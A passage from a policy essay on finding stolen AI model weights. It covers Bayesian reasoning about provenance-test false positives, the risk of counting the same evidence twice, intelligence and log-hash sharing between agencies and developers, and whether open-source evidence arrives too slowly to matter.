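The figures in the following calculation are illustrative, not measured. A hypothetical analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a particular organisation is running stolen weights. Some doubt is reasonable, since the known thefts from AI companies involved things other than weights. In the latest theft Toner lists, from April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of material from Mercor, which supplies training data. But four terabytes is about the size of a leading model, so thieves have already taken that much data from a company in the industry.

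The odds that the organisation has stolen weights start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The analyst finds a job advert that is twice as likely if it has stolen weights, which raises the odds to 2 to 49, a probability of about 4 per cent. Next, a provenance test returns a match. The test detects 80 per cent of stolen models and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of others, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.001, or 800. The odds rise to 1,600 to 49, a probability of about 97 per cent.

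If the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models, the ratio is only 16, and the same two clues lead to odds of 32 to 49.

| Evidence | 0.1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Match alone | 94% | 25% |
| Advert and match | 97% | 40% |

The advert makes little difference when the test is good, but raises the probability from 25 to 40 per cent when the test is poor. It would then badly mislead an analyst who overrated it.

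Some real tests perform about as well as the better one in the table. Ivica Nikolić's team developed a test that compares models' answers, and Li and colleagues ran it on the published models they had collected. It recognised 146 of 160 descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons with the founding models of other families, a rate of 0.04 per cent. Because that rate is based on a single false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2 per cent. Even then, the likelihood ratio would be about 460, enough to raise a 2 per cent prior to 90 per cent without the advert.

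A stated error level may also mean something other than the false-positive rate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lists a model's likely relatives. In one experiment, run at a 5 per cent error level with 50 candidates, two of them truly related, the list was complete 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The method therefore wrongly included any given unrelated model less than half of 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who used 5 per cent as the false-positive rate in the calculation would have understated the strength of this evidence more than tenfold.

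A low false-positive rate on unrelated models can also mislead, because distilled and remotely accessed models don't belong to that group. The next table uses invented figures for all five explanations and a test that compares answers.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-trained | 40% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Open-weight | 38% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
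| Distilled | 15% | 30% | 44% |
| Remotely accessed | 5% | 80% | 39% |
| Stolen | 2% | 80% | 16% |

The match nearly rules out the first two explanations but leaves only a 16 per cent chance of theft. The relevant false-positive rate is the average across all explanations other than theft, which here is nearly 9 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Comparing the weights themselves would avoid most of this problem.

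Analysts can also go wrong by counting one piece of evidence twice. Imagine that the poor test, with its 5 per cent false-positive rate, reports a match on one set of questions and then on another. Multiplying by 16 twice would turn the 4 per cent left by the advert into 91 per cent. But if the first match was a false alarm, it had a cause, such as both developers training on the same web pages, and that cause would probably affect the second set of questions too. The second ratio therefore has to take the first result as given:

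second ratio = P(second match | first match, stolen) / P(second match | first match, not stolen)

If a second match follows 95 per cent of true first matches and 60 per cent of false ones, the ratio of these two rates is about 1.6 and the probability rises from 40 to 51 per cent. If a second match always follows the first, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40 per cent.

### What agencies and developers could add

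A signal that is very weak evidence of theft can still help an intelligence agency decide where to look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that agencies begin a search for covert projects by identifying the people and organisations likely to be involved, then use informants and intercepted communications. Open sources are well suited to that first step. For example, if one of 500 organisations has stolen weights, and a signal appears at 80 per cent of thieves and 8 per cent of others, about 40 organisations would show the signal. An agency that investigated only those would have an 80 per cent chance of including the thief. Each of them would still have only about a 2 per cent chance of being the thief, so a public accusation based on the signal alone would nearly always be wrong.

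Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. Those services can also operate without the suspect's cooperation. An informant who brought out a few pages of a secret model's answers would give the original developer something to test, and a single layer of the weights might be enough for a conclusive comparison.

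It would be safer for the agency to bring its sample to the developer for comparison than for the developer to send out the original weights, which would create another copy that could be stolen. If neither side trusted the other, an auditor could do the comparison inside the developer's building, an arrangement Toner describes for other sensitive information.

Even so, the developer would have to tell the government some things in advance. An agency can't recognise the skills of an unreleased model if it doesn't know the model exists, and The Cipher Brief calls for officials to learn about such models before a thief does. The developer would also need to disclose suspicious transfers, the date it finished each model, and whether the weights contain a watermark or a planted trigger. It could keep the watermark's secret key and the trigger to itself and run the tests in-house. The agency would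 take a risk too, because a text sample it sent for testing might reveal who had supplied it.

Sharing logs is harder because American companies aren't sure what the law allows. According to CNAS, they worry about competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code and could discover a shared attacker without showing each other the text. Changing one word produces a completely different ordinary hash, so this works best against attackers who reuse their prompts. CNAS also proposes that the NSA share what it knows about attackers' identities, and that the government sponsor security clearances for a few employees at each major developer. CNAS designed these measures to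 counter distillation, but a company investigating a theft would need the same channels.

Open sources can also correct secret ones. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both models by 20 January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 the following month. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the stated period still ends before either American model was available. Somebody should therefore check the advisory's other details against public release dates, though the mistake doesn't disprove the accusation of distillation.

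### Is open evidence too slow?

Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with the frontier, and papers and procurement notices often take longer than that to become public. By the time an analyst had built a case, hackers with a stolen model would have finished their work and could have switched to an open-weight model they could download legally.

Secret collection may not be fast enough either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that states may struggle to detect hidden AI projects even with their intelligence services. The hardware for one stolen model would also be very hard to find among the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and that about a million would remain unaccounted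 for after further work. A hundred chips would be about one ten-thousandth of those.

But a secret becomes harder to keep as more people and machines are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that hiding a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but doesn't rule it out. If each person who knew about a stolen model had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any month, 50 people would have an 18 per cent chance of exposing it within four months and a 45 per cent chance within a year. With 1,000 people, the chance within four months would be 98 per cent. These figures are invented too, and they assume that people leak independently and that somebody recognises the leak.

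Whistleblowers could speed up detection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that people inside a secret project may come forward because they fear what they are building. That is plausible for a project to create a machine far more intelligent than people, but less so for an officer who uses a stolen model to translate documents. The officer may not know where the model came from and would face severe punishment for talking.

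The reply is convincing when a whole army or industry uses the stolen model. It does little to answer the objection when the users are 50 hackers with 100 chips, who could do serious damage in four months and would probably still be undiscovered by then. Late evidence would still be useful in that case, because the developer may not know that anyone broke in, and the thief may still be able to get back in and reach the developer's newer models.
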